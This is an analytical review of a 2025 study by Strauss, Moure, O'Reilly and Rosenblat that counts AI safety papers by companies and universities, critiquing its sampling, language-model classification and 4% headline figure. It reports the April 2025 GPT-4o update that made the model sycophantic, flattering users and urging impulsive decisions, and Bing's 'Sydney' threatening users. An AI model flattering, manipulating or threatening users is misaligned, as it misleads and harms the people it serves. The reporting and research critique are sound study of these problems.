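# "Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research": the study by Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and Rosenblat

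## The question the study asked and why its authors expected a gap

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, is a study of what AI companies and universities publish about the safety of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. The authors wanted to know how much research deals with AI products in everyday use, and concluded that very little does. They gathered 9,439 papers dated between January 2020 and March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability papers, meaning work that identifies or reduces harms from AI or makes models more reliable. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) issued the study as a working paper in April 2025, and a peer-reviewed version followed in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2026.

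The four authors worked together at the AI Disclosures Project, which the SSRC launched in July 2024 to develop best practices for what companies disclose about their AI models. Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, and Ilan Strauss, an economist, direct the project. Sruly Rosenblat, a computer science graduate, has led research on detecting copyrighted material in companies' AI training data, according to the SSRC. Isobel Moure is a researcher with a Barnard College degree in cognitive science and computer science, according to the SSRC's staff page *Isobel Moure*.

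The project began with a thesis, before it had any counts. In its launch statement, quoted in Social Science Space's *New SSRC Project Aims to Develop AI Principles for Private Sector* (2024), the SSRC complained that governance frameworks focus on what models can do, bad actors and the security of sensitive domains, and miss the risks that come from companies competing for market share and profit. For example, a company might rush to gain scale while the market is young, or identify a danger and then spend too little on countering it. O'Reilly and Strauss had both come from research on digital platforms, and O'Reilly had helped to run a project on how large technology firms use algorithms to extract money from the businesses around them. As a publisher, O'Reilly also has a commercial interest in copyright, one of the subjects the authors report as neglected. Researchers usually test ideas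 they already find plausible, so this background doesn't discredit the study, but it is a reason to look closely at how the authors drew their categories.

### Before and after release

Suppose a company builds a chatbot. Before release, its researchers train it on human ratings so that it answers helpfully and refuses dangerous requests, run it through fixed sets of test questions, and pay people to try to trick it. All of this is pre-deployment research. After release, some people use the chatbot through the company's own app, which may remember their earlier conversations. Others use it inside another firm's product, such as one from a lender that has added its own instructions, documents and filters. Post-deployment research examines what happens in these settings, for instance whether borrowers get wrong answers about their loans, or whether lonely users come to depend on the app.

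The authors give several reasons to expect different behaviour in laboratory tests and in real-world use. Somebody has to write and label each test question in advance, so the tests cover failures researchers already know about and miss new kinds of misuse. The test questions are also very probably in the next model's training data. A product also combines the model with recommender systems, stored user data and moderation filters, and its owner may have tuned it to hold attention or to sell things. In the authors' summary of the paper, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), Strauss wrote that OpenAI's published studies "perfect crash-test dummies without examining real-world collisions".

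People with quite different priorities accept much of this. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out that a limited set of tests is weak evidence of how a system will behave in the many situations it will meet after release. They add that a model with internet access can do more harm than the same model without it, and so needs different tests.

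### The earlier survey

Delaney, Guest and Williams had also done the earlier work closest to the new study. They collected papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024, on what they call safe AI development, which means building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They sorted the 80 qualifying papers by hand, putting each in the best-fitting of 11 categories.

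| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including of answers that people struggle to assess | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
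| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency to gather power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make a model's statements match what it has learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find safer foundations than today's methods, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models with bad traits on purpose, to study them | 1 |
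| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage from a model that works against its developer | 0 |

Strauss and colleagues widened this scope by adding Meta and Microsoft, and called the five companies Corporate AI. For comparison, they included six American universities, which they called Academic AI: Carnegie Mellon (CMU), MIT, NYU, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. Their study period started two years earlier and ended eight months later. Most importantly, their definition of safety research covers a model's whole life, including the period after release.

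Delaney and colleagues had excluded that period from their survey, yet the new study describes its results as broadly confirming theirs. That is reasonable for the weight that companies give to testing and to alignment (training a model to behave as people intend). But the older survey provides no evidence on whether research neglects deployed systems, because it had no category for papers about them.

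### Lawsuits, sales and catastrophe

The authors begin their explanation of the gap with access to evidence. A company that runs a chatbot keeps records, known as telemetry, of prompts, outputs, errors and safety filter activations. These records are the best available evidence of harm from chatbots in use, but outsiders rarely see them.

If an employee found in the telemetry that the chatbot gave one group of patients worse medical advice than another, publishing the finding would give evidence to people who want to sue the company and a selling point to its competitors. The company therefore has a reason to withhold such findings, or not to look for them. Research on alignment and testing carries less of this risk and tends to improve the product, so the company does and publishes that instead. The authors cite the precedent of Facebook, which withheld internal research on how its algorithms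 affected users.

Independent work by Delaney and colleagues supports parts of this argument. They observe that a company may be more likely to lose a negligence case if it demonstrably knew of a danger in its product. They also say that the largest benefit of training on human feedback, the biggest category in their survey, is a more helpful product. But they count reputation as a reason to do safety research, and recall the damage to Microsoft when "Sydney", an alter ego of its Bing chatbot, threatened users. A company that fears a repeat has good reason to study how its product behaves in public, but little reason to publish the results. The incentive argument is therefore much stronger as an account of what companies publish than of what they investigate.

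The other cause Strauss and colleagues name is concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. They write in the abstract that attention to deployment has waned as "commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns have taken precedence". They trace alignment and evaluation research back to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who locate the danger in the model itself, once it is capable enough to act on its own. People with this view give great weight to an unlikely catastrophe and want to find the flaw before release. Strauss and colleagues say the view took hold in the companies and later spread to universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They cite OpenAI as evidence of a change, because its early publications dealt with misuse and social effects after release.

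Both causes push research towards alignment and testing, so the totals cannot be used to tell them apart. The older survey's finer categories help a little. Power-seeking, model organisms and control, the topics closest to the fear of a model turning on its makers, had four papers between them, against 31 for human feedback, which suggests commercial motives more than ideological ones. Interpretability fits that explanation less well, because it had 19 papers and its commercial payoff is indirect. In any case, 80 papers is a small sample for drawing conclusions about anybody's motives.

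### The GPT-4o episode

A test case arose just as the working paper came out. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version.

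OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. Such a model is trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before launch, the update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and the company tracked their reactions. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and launched the update. It later said this was the wrong decision.

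In the AI Disclosures Project post, Strauss and colleagues focus on one admission in OpenAI's post-mortem: "We also didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy." They take it to mean that OpenAI saw no need to monitor for such behaviour after release, and they call this a systematic, industry-wide pattern.

That seems to stretch the sentence. It comes from a passage on why the review before launch failed, and OpenAI uses "deployment process" there to mean the checks a model goes through before it reaches users. OpenAI did watch early usage after launch, and it noticed the problem within about two days. It lacked a test for it before release. The A/B test is also awkward for the authors. It provided the kind of evidence from real users that they want more of, but the evidence was misleading because OpenAI had measured whether people liked the answers.

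Still, the episode supports them in part. None of the formal tests detected the flattery, which became obvious only after wide release. OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance, which is clearly a harm that arises from use, but their work played no part in the decision to launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also concluded that the company had released the update too early.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, did not think commerce was to blame. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) called the affair "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error", which Strauss et al. paraphrase as an honest technical mistake, and objected that so many well-informed people saw malice in it. Lambert argued that OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had built tests to match, and that reinforcement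 learning always optimises whichever reward is easiest to raise. Lambert granted that companies feel pressure to retain users, but reported from conversations with the people who train model behaviour that they were not thinking about retention. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, Lambert sounded less certain, leaving open whether the change had been "somewhat intentional" and admitting to not knowing how much influence those researchers have when the leadership wants growth.

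The authors reply that even an honest mistake had a commercial cause, because competition for market share led OpenAI to ship the update despite conflicting signals. That may be true, but they explain the publication record by a different mechanism. Competition leads companies to rush out bad releases whether or not anyone has published research on the harm, and in this case people had. Lambert notes that sycophancy was far from new to the research literature, and the study cites Anthropic's papers on it.

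### Why a count of papers cannot settle the motive

Even if the counts matched the authors' expectations exactly, including the headline figure of 4% for corporate papers on high-risk uses, fear of lawsuits would be only one possible explanation. Some quite innocent arrangements would also produce that figure.

A company might study harms in use intensively and publish none of it. Delaney and colleagues call unpublished work a potentially significant limitation of their own survey, which is why they analysed incentives separately. The reasons they list for not publishing are often mundane. A result might help a competitor or an attacker, or nobody wants to write a paper. Counts can also miss published work. They counted no papers on multi-agent safety, yet Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent systems and had released a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents.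 The search missed some of this work because the title lacked the right keyword or the first author worked somewhere else.

Companies and universities might also have divided the work sensibly. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits academia because it does not require the largest models and lends itself to papers. The same could be said of much research on use. A medical school can observe how its doctors work with a chatbot, while only a few firms can train a leading model. If each does what it is best placed to do, companies will publish on alignment and universities on how hospitals use AI, even if nobody is hiding anything.

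The authors have a decent answer to both points. Regulators and patients cannot use findings that stay inside a company, whatever the reason for keeping them there. And universities cannot take over the study of harms in use while companies hold the records that would reveal them. The case for a gap in public knowledge therefore does not depend on companies' motives, though the case for the proposed remedy partly does. Strauss and colleagues want companies to open some of their telemetry to outsiders in return for legal protection. That is a good bargain if companies stay quiet because they fear lawsuits. It would change much less if they are guarding secrets from competitors or sincerely believe that the greater danger lies elsewhere.

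## How the papers were collected, sorted and counted

The counts come from a largely automated procedure. Strauss and colleagues searched a database for papers on generative AI, used keywords and a language model to pick out the ones about safety, had the model sort those by topic, and divided credit for the papers among institutions. Several of their choices affect how big the gap looks.

### Collecting the papers

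Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a free database of research publications. The search covered work dated January 2020 to March 2025 with at least one author at one of the eleven institutions. The title or abstract also had to contain one of these terms: "language model", "large language model", "LLM", "GPT", "BERT", "transformer", "generative model" or "foundation model". GPT and BERT are families of language models, both based on the transformer design.

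Some of these terms are too broad. "Transformer" is also the name of a piece of electrical equipment, and people use BERT models mainly to classify text. Some of the 9,439 papers therefore probably have little to do with generative AI, which lowers every percentage calculated from that total. The search could also miss relevant papers, such as a psychologist's study of teenagers and their "AI companions" whose abstract doesn't name the underlying technology. People who study products in use seem more likely to write that way than people who train models, so this omission probably exaggerates the gap.

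OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so for roughly 35 of the 63 months the study covers, there was hardly any mass-market chatbot to study. A lack of papers about chatbot users in 2021 doesn't show that researchers neglected them. The authors split some counts into 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, which helps, but their headline figures pool all the years.

The authors chose the eleven institutions for their large research contributions, which suits a study of influence better than a study of harm. The five companies do not include Character.AI, whose companion chatbots are the subject of lawsuits the authors cite. Three of the six universities (CMU, MIT and UC Berkeley) have no medical school of their own, so the sample is a poor guide to how much academics study AI in hospitals. The study treats Google and DeepMind together as "Google DeepMind", and two of the four papers it found on content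 moderation are about screening Google's advertisements.

OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, and it omits work that companies publish only on their own websites. The authors therefore automatically copied the listings on Anthropic's and OpenAI's research pages and added data on both companies from Delaney and colleagues. They counted every research paper or research blog post from the two companies as generative AI research, whatever words it used. They left out product promotions, blog posts that only repeated a paper, and system cards.

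The counts leave out system cards, in which companies describe the tests, risks and limits of the particular models they release. This is defensible, since universities publish nothing comparable, but it means the totals do not measure everything that companies disclose about their products. The authors cite one such card, for OpenAI's o1 model, when they discuss persuasion. They also cite company reports on criminals' use of chatbots, and it is unclear whether those count as research posts.

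Strauss and colleagues did not scrape Meta's website, and they acknowledge that this probably understates the influence of corporate research. It fairly obviously lowered Meta's count, which is 64 papers after the adjustment for authorship explained below. OpenAI has the same number and Microsoft has 369, although Meta has a large research laboratory that publishes openly. The researchers also did not use the list of DeepMind papers that Delaney and colleagues had already compiled.

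The authors next removed editorials, letters, corrections and retractions. They then matched papers by title to remove duplicates, generally keeping the peer-reviewed version. Matching by title misses duplicates whose titles changed between versions.

The process missed at least one important paper, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022, which described the training method later used for ChatGPT and has about 13,000 citations. The authors note that it seems to be absent from their data, which contain only what they call an earlier version, with a different title and no citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total in the study, 17,709 citations, by almost three-quarters. It would also strengthen the authors' conclusion that corporate alignment research dominates the field, because InstructGPT is research of that kind.

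They filled in missing abstracts from publishers' services and took citation counts from Google Scholar, accepting approximate title matches where necessary. Even so, 92 abstracts and 43 citation counts were missing from what they call the final dataset. This could mean all 9,439 papers, in which case the loss is trivial, or only the 1,178 safety and reliability papers, in which case the model had to sort 8% of them by title alone.

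### Deciding what counts as safety research

The authors first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained at least one of 23 terms, including "safety", "control", "bias", "risk", "evaluation", "testing", "alignment", "robustness" and "trust". This removed about half of the papers. They then used a language model to check whether each remaining paper was about safety and reliability, which removed most of them and left 1,178.

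Words like "evaluation" appear in many machine-learning abstracts, so the first stage lets in plenty of irrelevant work. The second stage can remove it, but cannot recover papers that the first wrongly rejected. The first stage's word list includes the laboratory topics "benchmarking" and "interpretability", but lacks "harm", "misuse", "misinformation", "hallucination", "persuasion" and "copyright". A paper on how well chatbots persuade voters could be rejected because it lacks a word like "risk". Some relevant papers do seem to have been excluded at one stage or the other, since in a separate search of all the papers for misinformation terms, only 38% of the matches were among the safety and reliability papers.

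The study is also unclear about which model filtered and sorted the papers. The introduction names OpenAI's o3-mini, a note under a chart names GPT-4o-mini, and the appendix names o4-mini for the filter and o3-mini for the sorting into categories. These models could classify the same abstract differently, so nobody could repeat the sorting exactly from the published description.

A bigger problem is that "Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" reports no check of the model's labels against human ones, such as having someone read a sample of abstracts and count how often the model got them right. Such checks are feasible. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes statistics on AI safety research, had staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology label articles by hand over several rounds, then built a classifier from those labels, holding some records back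 to validate it.

Other projects that checked their language models found errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that models sorting governance documents tended to overstate what a document covered when it contained governance-related language. A similar bias is possible in this study, because every abstract that reached the second stage contained a safety-related word. In the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, spot checks suggested that about 20% of a model's severity ratings for AI incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. Both tasks differ from sorting research papers, so the 20% figure does not apply to this study, but the study's error rate is unlikely to be close to zero.

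Random classification errors would probably not create a gap. Suppose that 300 papers are really about testing and 20 about post-deployment risks, and that the model wrongly moves 5% of each group into the other. The small group loses one paper and gains 15, so it grows from 20 to 34. Random errors therefore tend to inflate rare topics. The study's conclusion is at risk only if the model consistently errs in one direction, for instance by putting borderline papers into alignment.

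Peer review does not appear to have changed the selection, since the abstract of the 2026 *IEEE Access* version gives the same dates and paper totals. It renames the safety and reliability papers "risk and reliability" papers, arguably a better name for a collection that includes work on bias and privacy. It does not mention a human check. The 2025 working paper lists a public repository for the code and data. With the data, an outsider could label a couple of hundred abstracts in a few days and resolve much of the doubt about how the papers were sorted.

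### The eight categories

The model then put each of the 1,178 papers into exactly one category, using the title, the abstract and a short definition of each category.

| Category | What the authors put in it |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Measuring models' abilities, risks and flaws, including benchmarks and audits |
| Alignment (pre-deployment) | Making models helpful, harmless and faithful to people's intentions; also deception, power-seeking and reward hacking (scoring well in training by unintended means) |
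| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Effects of products on the market, including addictiveness, persuasion, sycophancy and design for profit or engagement |
| Ethics and bias | Systemic bias in data, training and alignment, and harm to marginalised groups |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Dangers from AI agents, acting alone or with one another |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models reach their outputs |
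| Policy and governance | Laws, standards, institutions and corporate disclosure |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on models, misuse by bad actors, privacy violations and theft of models |

The alignment category has "pre-deployment" in its name, so an alignment paper counts as work on unreleased models even if its authors analysed thousands of real conversations. The study's finding that companies concentrate on pre-deployment research is therefore partly a result of the label.

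Papers on sycophancy show why sorting was difficult. The definitions place the topic under post-deployment risks, but Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, some of them fairly well cited, ended up in alignment and other categories. A 2023 Anthropic paper they list found that people and the reward models trained on their preferences sometimes rate a well-written flattering answer above a correct one. Because the paper describes how a chatbot treats its users and traces this to how companies train it, it could reasonably go under post-deployment risks or alignment, but the model had to put it in one.

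The testing and evaluation category has no stage in its name, but "Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" treats it as mostly pre-deployment. A footnote describes a rough check of this, in which the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to classify the testing papers from their titles and abstracts. Only about 15–35% dealt substantively with post-deployment issues. However, one of the models supplied its own definition of post-deployment, both left many papers unclassified, and Claude assigned most of its unclassified papers to pre-deployment "when pushed". Testing is the largest corporate category and post-deployment risks one of the smallest, so moving even 15% of the testing papers to post-deployment would noticeably change the results, but the study keeps them all under testing.

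Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and Rosenblat treat bias inconsistently. The abstract describes model bias as a deployment-stage issue that companies now pay less attention to. Yet they define bias as arising from data, training and alignment, and they write elsewhere that researchers traditionally trace it to training data, a model's weights or fine-tuning. If alignment counts as pre-deployment research, then by the same logic most bias research does too. Biased decisions, in hiring or medical triage for example, hurt people after release, but so does the misbehaviour that alignment researchers try to prevent.

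### Dividing the credit

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the study uses fractional authorship. An institution with *k* of a paper's *n* authors receives *k/n* of the paper and *k/n* of its citations. For example, suppose a paper has 100 citations and four authors, two at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the study. OpenAI gets 0.5 papers and 50 citations, Stanford gets 0.25 papers and 25 citations, and the remaining quarter is not counted.

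This stops a company from getting full credit for a paper to which one employee contributed. It also gives every author equal weight, so the student who did the experiments counts the same as the tenth author listed. An author with several employers is counted under only one of them, with priority given to the eleven institutions. The paper doesn't explain which one is counted when a Stanford professor also works at Google.

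The adjustment reduces the count of safety and reliability papers from 1,178 to 693. Academic AI falls from 795 to 438 and Corporate AI from 383 to 255, so the corporate share rises from about 33% to 37%. Corporate AI loses a smaller proportion of its papers because they have fewer outside authors.

Despite its name, the "All Generative AI" row in the table of unadjusted totals excludes the safety papers. Otherwise the table's four numbers would not add up to 9,439. Those numbers also don't include papers written jointly by a company and a university, unless the authors counted each one twice or assigned it to one side. The authors say such collaborations were surprisingly rare, so the effect is probably small.

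### The search for risk areas

The categories describe types of research, so they don't show how many papers deal with hospitals or banks. To measure that, the authors searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for risk-area keywords, whether or not the filter had classed the papers as safety research. This search produced the 4% figure and also let the authors recover some of the sycophancy papers that had been classed under alignment.

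| Risk area | Sample terms |
|---|---|
| Medical | hospital, clinician, health insurance |
| Finance | finance, financial |
| Commercial | advertisements, marketing, hiring, recruiting |
| Misinformation | misinformation, disinformation, spam, phishing |
| Behavioural | sycophancy, addictive, persuasion, reward-hacking |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors, factual inaccuracy |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits, testing standards |
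| Copyright | copyright violations, copyrighted material, copyright law, data attribution |

A few papers apparently matched more than one area, since the areas add up to slightly more than the combined total. A match shows only that a word occurs, so an abstract that mentions the financial cost of training a model counts under finance. The search also misses a study of real borrowers that uses the word "loan" throughout. Reward hacking is an odd inclusion because it counts here as a behavioural risk of deployed systems, but the category definitions place it under pre-deployment alignment.

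Missing words are probably the greater problem. The authors introduce each list with "includes", so the full search patterns may be longer than the published ones. If the published lists are complete, the medical search lacks "patient", "doctor" and "medical", and the copyright search would miss an abstract about "copyright infringement", the ordinary legal term.

The behavioural list matters most for the authors' argument, because they report that none of the papers cover addiction or forming relationships with AI. The published terms include "addictive" but not "addiction", and they have no word for companionship, attachment, loneliness or emotional dependence. The search would have found a paper on people who fall in love with chatbots only if its abstract used one of the published terms.

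## What the counts show and what the 4% figure measures

Strauss and colleagues draw two main conclusions from their counts: that companies' research has far more influence than universities' research, and that very little of it deals with risky uses of AI. The evidence for the first is fairly good, but the evidence for the second rests largely on the 4% figure, which they describe in several ways that can't all be right.

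### Papers and citations

After the adjustment for authorship, Academic AI has more than twice as many generative AI papers as Corporate AI, but Corporate AI has about 50% more citations.

| Institution | Citations | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 69,453 | 969 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 17,709 | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 12,584 | 64 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 11,973 | 369 | 32 |
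| Anthropic | 8,127 | 62 | 131 |
| **Corporate AI** | **119,845** | **1,527** | **78** |
| Stanford | 19,701 | 828 | 24 |
| CMU | 17,030 | 878 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 13,010 | 433 | 30 |
| MIT | 12,276 | 607 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 9,705 | 421 | 23 |
| NYU | 7,136 | 411 | 17 |
| **Academic AI** | **78,858** | **3,578** | **22** |

Google DeepMind has more citations than the top four universities combined, and 58% of the corporate total. The other four companies together have about 50,000 citations, well below the universities' total, though their average per paper is still high, at around 90. "Corporate AI" is therefore an uneven group, made up of one very large publisher, three companies with a few dozen famous papers each, and Microsoft, which resembles a good university, with an average per paper barely above the University of Washington's.

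Citations measure attention, and the authors concede in a footnote that citations do not capture originality. They suggest that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies then refine, and give transformers as one example. That is an odd choice, since mostly Google researchers introduced the transformer.

Companies might also get more citations simply because they work on more popular topics. To test this, the authors ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an outcome depends on other facts. Here the outcome is that a paper belongs to the most-cited 1%:

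logit(Pr(top 1%)) = β₀ + β(topic) + γ(group) + δ(topic, group)

The topic is one of the eight safety categories or "not safety", and the group is Corporate AI or Academic AI. The last term lets the corporate advantage differ by topic. The authors report that corporate authorship raises the probability from 2% or less to as much as 9%.

This is decent evidence that topic does not explain the whole advantage, but the 9% figure is unreliable. Because the formula has a term for every combination of topic and group, it only reproduces the share of top papers in each of the 18 combinations. If the 1% refers to the full dataset, there are about 94 top papers, or five per combination on average, so a few top papers could produce a high figure in a small category. The formula also doesn't account for the year of publication. A paper from 2020 had five years to collect citations, compared with about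 one for a paper from 2024, so age could explain some of the gap.

### Alignment and testing

The companies' lead in citations is even larger in safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities. Most of that lead comes from papers in two categories, alignment and testing and evaluation, and corporate output in both grew quickly over the period. Corporate research on policy and post-deployment risks stayed low, and the authors found hardly any on the safety of AI agents, despite the commercial boom in agents.

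Companies and universities look more even when papers are counted. Google DeepMind is the only company that publishes more safety and reliability papers than any university. But companies devote about 17% of their generative AI papers to safety, compared with 12% for universities. Strauss and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, although it surely belongs beside any claim that companies neglect risk. They could fairly reply that much of this research also improves the companies' products.

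They also found that several institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. To explain DeepMind's fall, they cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons, and its shift from pure research towards the Gemini chatbot. Those explanations may well be right, but output also fell noticeably at CMU, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no competing chatbots, so part of the decline may have a more ordinary cause, such as delays in the database.

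The charts omit any category in which an institution had fewer than ten papers or fewer than 150 citations, so a company with nine papers on bias would appear to have none.

### What the 4% is a share of

The keyword search for the eight risk areas found 67 papers from Corporate AI and 217 from Academic AI. These are 4% (67 of 1,527) and 6% (217 of 3,578) of all the generative AI papers from each group. Most of the papers in those totals have nothing to do with safety. For example, the 1,527 would include a paper on training models faster, even though such a paper would have no reason to discuss hospitals.

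In its summary post, the AI Disclosures Project misstates this as "fully 96%" of corporate safety outputs stopping at concerns that arise before deployment. The other 96% is 1,460 papers, but Corporate AI has only 255 safety and reliability papers in total, so at least 1,200 of the 1,460 are not safety research. The post's opening line makes a smaller error by giving 4% as the share for generative AI papers in general, when the figure for companies and universities together is 5.6%.

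The authors don't publish the share of corporate *safety* papers that deal with the eight areas, but their table allows a rough estimate. For each area, it gives the percentage of matching papers that were also safety and reliability papers, for example 55% in accuracy and 18% in finance. Applying those percentages to the corporate counts gives about 32 papers, or 12% of the 255 corporate safety papers. The same calculation for Academic AI gives about 82 of 438, or 19%.

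The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that a matching paper is equally likely to be a safety paper whether it came from a company or a university, which is needed because the table pools the two. The second is that no paper falls into two areas, which is nearly true. The first assumption matters a lot, because the corporate share could be as low as 2% if the safety papers in each area came from universities wherever possible, and as high as 26% if they came from companies wherever possible. So 12% is only a plausible middle value, and anyone with the dataset could replace it with an exact count. If it is about right, companies still trail universities, but their share is three times the 4% given in the post.

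The 96% is also hard to reconcile with the authors' own rough check, which put the share of testing papers on post-deployment issues at 15–35%. Four per cent of 255 is about ten papers. If testing made up a third of the corporate safety papers, the check would imply 13 to 30 post-deployment papers in that category alone. The authors add that the split was "roughly even" for academic and corporate research. The wording is unclear, but they probably mean that the two groups had similar shares, since an equal split between pre- and post-deployment papers would contradict the 15–35%. In that case, companies were no worse than universities at covering post-deployment issues in testing, the largest category of corporate safety research.

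### Companies and universities, area by area

The keyword search is most useful for its comparison with universities, because nobody knows what percentage of papers *should* deal with medicine or misinformation. In the table below, the figures in brackets are shares of each group's generative AI papers, and the last column combines both groups.

| Risk area | Academic AI papers | Corporate AI papers | Academic AI citations | Corporate AI citations | Also safety papers |
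|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) | 880 | 1,239 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) | 1,385 | 548 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) | 1,737 | 1,748 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) | 282 | 971 | 55% |
| Behavioural | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) | 198 | 581 | 38% |
| Commercial | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 279 | 39 | 28% |
| Disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) | 226 | 122 | 85% |
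| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) | 41 | 19 | 94% |

Companies trail clearly in medicine and misinformation. At the universities' rates they would have published about 23 papers in each, but they published nine and eight respectively. In finance they would have published 15 instead of nine, a gap small enough to be chance. In the behavioural, commercial, disclosure and copyright areas, the rates are close and the counts so small that two or three papers either way would change which rate is higher.

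Strauss and colleagues understate the widest gaps. They write that academic papers outnumber corporate ones "3 or 5 times" in misinformation and medicine, but the counts in their table give ratios of nearly seven to one in misinformation and nearly six to one in medicine. The text also gives 57 academic medical papers, while the table gives 53. These slips do not affect the argument. The authors had already corrected an error that Changbai Li of Oregon State University spotted in the first version of the working paper.

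By contrast, companies publish on accuracy at twice the universities' rate. This category covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors, and it accounts for more than a third of the companies' matches. The higher rate fits poorly with the theory that fear of lawsuits keeps companies from publishing, because the authors list hallucinations and coding errors among the "core business liabilities" that companies neglect. It fits better with their other explanation, that companies publish research that improves the product, since customers want fewer hallucinations. Without accuracy, the corporate rate falls to about 3% and the academic rate to a little over 5%.

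Corporate papers have more citations than academic ones in medicine, accuracy and behavioural risks, and slightly more in finance. The nine corporate medical papers average 138 citations, and the 53 academic ones average 17. A few well-known papers probably account for most of this difference, but "Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" uses citations as its measure of influence, and by that measure companies lead in half of the areas they are said to neglect.

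Overall, Corporate AI would have needed about 26 more papers in just over five years to match the universities' 6%, which is a real but modest difference. The stronger finding in the table is how little either group published on some of these subjects. For example, they published five papers on copyright between them while nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers were under way.

### Keywords and deployment

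Even a perfect count of these keywords would not accurately measure post-deployment research. The study's list of behavioural papers includes Google DeepMind's laboratory tests of whether its models had dangerous capabilities, including persuasion. A company can also study millions of real conversations and use none of the search terms in its paper.

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) shows that companies did such work within the study period. It describes a system in which AI models group and summarise millions of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, so that staff can see patterns of use without reading individual chats. Strauss and colleagues object that the paper covers only people who use Anthropic's own app and leaves out businesses that build on the model. This is a good objection, since a lender's chatbot may behave quite differently from the app. But it concerns how much of deployment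 a company studies, while the AI Disclosures Project claimed that fewer than one in twenty corporate papers examine what happens once real people use a system. The keyword search cannot support that claim, whether the true figure is higher or lower.

The authors are more careful in the body of the working paper, where they accept that post-deployment considerations "do appear in Corporate AI research but remain peripheral" and cite Microsoft's lessons from trying to break 100 of its generative AI products. The counts are consistent with this weaker claim.

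### Do only academics study bias?

Two of the paper's claims are absolute, which makes them easier to check. One is that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers".

In October 2024, OpenAI published *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a large study of bias by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues that tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names, which it can store and reuse. The researchers took the opening messages of real chats and had the model answer each one as if the user had a different name. Another language model then compared the answers in pairs and looked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Because a chatbot's answers also vary at random, they counted how often the difference fitted a stereotype and subtracted how often it reversed one.

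They applied the method to six models and 66 common tasks. Answer quality did not differ significantly between men's and women's names. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but the rate was above 2% when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. People's ratings agreed closely with the language model's on gender and less well on race.

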